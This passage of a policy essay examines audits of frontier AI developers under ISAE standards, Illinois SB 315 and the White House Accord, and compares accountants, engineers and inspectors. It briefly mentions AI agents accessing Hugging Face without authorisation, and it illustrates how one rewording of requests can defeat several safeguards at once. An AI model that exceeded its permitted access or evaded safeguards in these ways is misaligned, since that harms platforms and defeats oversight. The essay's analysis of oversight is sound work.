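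The minimalist review would give outsiders almost nothing to rely on. The reviewer could not tell from organisation charts whether anyone had run a particular test, because the charts only describe how the company intends to govern itself. The company would then announce the review without publishing the result. This announcement would be little more than a badge, which ISAE 3000 does not allow an auditor to substitute for a report.

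The comprehensive review is much closer to an assurance engagement, but once a year may not be often enough. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three would be released between reviews.

Reviews also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, dividing sensitive work among them, confining some documents to a reading room and logging every file the reviewers open. Someone outside the teams under review should keep this log, because a dishonest developer could use it to see which evidence had caught the reviewers' attention.

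Staff can be an important source of evidence. Employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not reported to their senior managers. They may also censor themselves, so it helps to interview them without their managers present.

### What internal audit could add

Internal auditors have a continuing presence at a company that outside evaluators lack. Gomez and colleagues argue that an internal audit function could cover matters that most outside assessments of developers leave out. Evaluation firms test particular capabilities, and security certifiers examine particular protections. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone gives assurance on company-wide governance, internal controls or compliance with safety frameworks. Risks from models that staff use before release also remain largely unexamined.

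An internal auditor would report directly to the board and should have unrestricted access to the company's information. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels and rate how quickly the findings at each level become outdated, based on their own judgement rather than measurements.

| Level | Examples of what the auditor would check | How fast findings become outdated | Cost and disruption |
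|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, reliability of safeguards | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), incident response | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, who can override a safety rule | Slowly | Low |

A company that sees these ratings might be tempted to audit only its governance, which is cheap and disrupts nobody but reveals little about its models. Governance findings can also become outdated faster than the table suggests, since a chief executive can override a release rule in an afternoon. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the levels, because a check at one level can reveal or make up for a failure at another.

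They favour a hybrid arrangement in which an employee, the chief audit executive, leads the function and brings in outside specialists. The company can then show the most sensitive material to its own staff and give the specialists only what they need. The arrangement could also help companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give their board or an equivalent body responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risks.

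Internal auditors are well placed to notice concealment by a research team. They might know that a test took place in May and ask why its results are missing from the June file, whereas an outsider might never hear of the test. Internal auditors have much less power when the chief executive is responsible for the concealment and the board doesn't want to know. The paper cites earlier work by Schuett, who doubted how independent internal audit could be in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

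### The Illinois law

Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires "large frontier developers" to undergo outside audits. The state legislature passed it on 29 May 2026, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), and it is now law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, a company counts as a large frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

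California and New York have similar laws on frontier models, but neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor examines both the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls for compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied", identify material deviations and make recommendations (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

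The developer writes some of the audit criteria itself. From 2028, the law requires it to publish a framework for its frontier models and to comply with that framework. The audit is therefore partly a legally required version of the compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe. A vague framework would be easier to satisfy, as with the benchmarks that online platforms set for themselves under the Digital Services Act. The duty to comply starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an audit in early 2028 could examine how a developer had designed its controls but would have little evidence of whether they worked over time, much like a type 1 report.

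The auditor must be an independent third party with "demonstrated competence", as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The auditor's fee must not depend on the audit's results. The auditor and developer must not have a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

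Audits must also be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules on auditing financial statements, which contain no tests for an AI safety framework. The phrase also does not specify whether the auditor should give limited or reasonable assurance. One firm might sample hundreds of internal records and another might interview ten managers, and both could argue they had followed best practice. ISAE 3000 or its American equivalent would be a sensible choice, because the auditor would then have to state the criteria and the level of assurance.

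The law is stronger on access. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that it publishes in redacted form, as Wilson Sonsini notes. But the developer knows what documents exist, and the auditor may not. If a test result has been deleted, no one can dispute whether it was "reasonably necessary" without first finding out about it.

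The public sees only a high-level summary, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to DLA Piper (2026), it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted report until five years after it stops deploying the model.

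The law firms differ on what the state can see. Crowell & Moring writes that the developer must give a copy of the report to the responsible state agency and the attorney general on request. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted copy. Both can be correct if the developer may redact the copy it hands over. The state could then be unable to check the auditor's reasoning on the most dangerous capabilities.

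Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements, except those made in good faith, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An honest mistake would therefore not normally bring a penalty under that prohibition. The penalties look small for a deliberate lie. In the inspection game, an auditee gains by misstating unless the chance of being caught exceeds *g* / (*g* + *P*), where *g* is the gain from an undetected misstatement and *P* is the penalty. If a lie let a developer release a model early and earn a hypothetical extra $50 million, a $1 million penalty would deter it only if the chance of being caught was above 98%. The real deterrent may be stronger, because lawsuits, lost customers and reputational damage could cost the developer far more than the fine.

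Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report problems, update the reporting employee monthly and give directors quarterly summaries. An auditor should ask to see the employees' reports, since they may describe something that no test would reveal.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of oversight. Each company would control and monitor its models, an internal team would check that the controls work, and an independent board committee would receive reports and see that the company fixes problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" would also assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

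Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Anyone could therefore reasonably call themselves an evaluator. The accord's criterion, that a system operates as intended, is also weak because the company decides what it intends. If a developer intends a monitoring system to detect half of all dangerous requests, the system meets the criterion by detecting half. Even a type 2 report under ISAE 3402 covers more, since its auditor also concludes on whether the company designed its controls suitably.

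The table compares the accord's assessment clause with the Illinois law.

| | Illinois law | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | A competent, independent third party without financial ties to the developer | An independent external auditor or evaluator |
| Criteria | The law, including compliance with the developer's framework | Whether controls operate as the company intends |
| Standard of work | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | None named |
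| Access | All reasonably necessary materials, unredacted | No terms |
| Who receives the results | The public, through a summary; state authorities, on request | The board committee |
| Penalty for false information | Up to $1 million, later $3 million | None |

In her Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who may carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and a firm might judge controls it had helped to design. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent checks on the assessors' quality.

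Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules of this kind could bring her firm business and keep out cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, similarly argues that proper rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Their commercial interest is a reason to examine the remedies closely, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the clause.

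Connor Martin, who does not write as an audit provider, is more critical. He was deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, whose agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that a government lawyer would strike both words from such an agreement. The companies also wrote that they are committed to the controls and audits, but nothing compels them to follow through. Martin's main concern is that companies will move staff and computing power into safety only if failures cost them more money than falling behind. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that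 voluntary self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that they had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

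Under these deadlines, an auditor hired in December might have to wait until the end of January to learn what standards the controls should meet, but ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria before the auditor accepts the work. The announcement also describes the auditor's job as monitoring model safety. If that means taking part in day-to-day monitoring, the auditor would become one of the controls and could not independently judge whether they worked.

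### Accountants, engineers and inspectors

Assurance standards work well for checking claims about what a company did. An auditor can check whether a developer ran its promised tests before release, whether only authorised staff could copy a model's weights, or whether the board saw a warning before it approved a launch. Accountants have long experience of testing controls, documenting evidence and dealing with clients who want a different conclusion.

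Assurance standards are much less useful for judging whether an AI developer's safeguards are sufficient than for checking whether they operated as intended. Safety engineers judge sufficiency by listing hazards, tracing how each could lead to harm and arguing that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Reviewers then look for flaws in the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails on 1 in 100 dangerous requests. If they fail independently, all three fail on 1 request in a million. But if one way of rewording requests defeats all three, and 1 request in 1,000 uses it, the combined failure rate is about a thousand times higher. An auditor could find that every safeguard operated as intended and miss this weakness, while an engineer who looked for common causes of failure might find it.

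Safety engineering, too, is difficult to apply to frontier models. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a valve fails from years of records, but a new model has no such records, and attackers adapt. The developer's staff would also supply most of the evidence for the safety argument. Even a careful hazard analysis would reach the wrong conclusion if it relied on a falsified test, so engineers need auditors to check where the evidence came from.

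Government inspectors can obtain some evidence that neither profession can. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists federal resources that no private firm can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing environments. OpenAI has an interest in the design of such a framework because it would be subject to it, but the point is hard to dispute for claims about weapons, since a private auditor may not legally be allowed to know what information would help someone build one.

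Governments can also compel people to answer questions. After a large number of AI agents accessed the platform Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the investigation will force executives to testify and companies to produce documents. A private investigator invited in by a developer would have to work with what the developer handed over. The investigator could compare the developer's logs with the platform's access records to help establish what the agents did there. But there might be no outside copy of the agents' messages to each other or their recorded reasoning, so the investigator might be unable to tell a missing file from one that never existed.

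Inspectors can be slow, short of expertise or open to political pressure. New York's reviews of employers under its hiring law seem to have missed many violations. Industry can also influence how much time inspectors get. A draft of President Trump's June 2026 executive order proposed giving the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. After companies and investors objected, the signed order allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

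Brundage and colleagues propose that private firms audit developers and that a non-profit body oversee the firms. The body would be modelled on the PCAOB, the American regulator of financial auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This arrangement would address Desai's complaint about the accord and make it riskier for an auditor to be lenient. To deal with concealment as well, the body would need the power to demand records from developers directly, because an auditor's files cannot contain evidence that the developer withheld.
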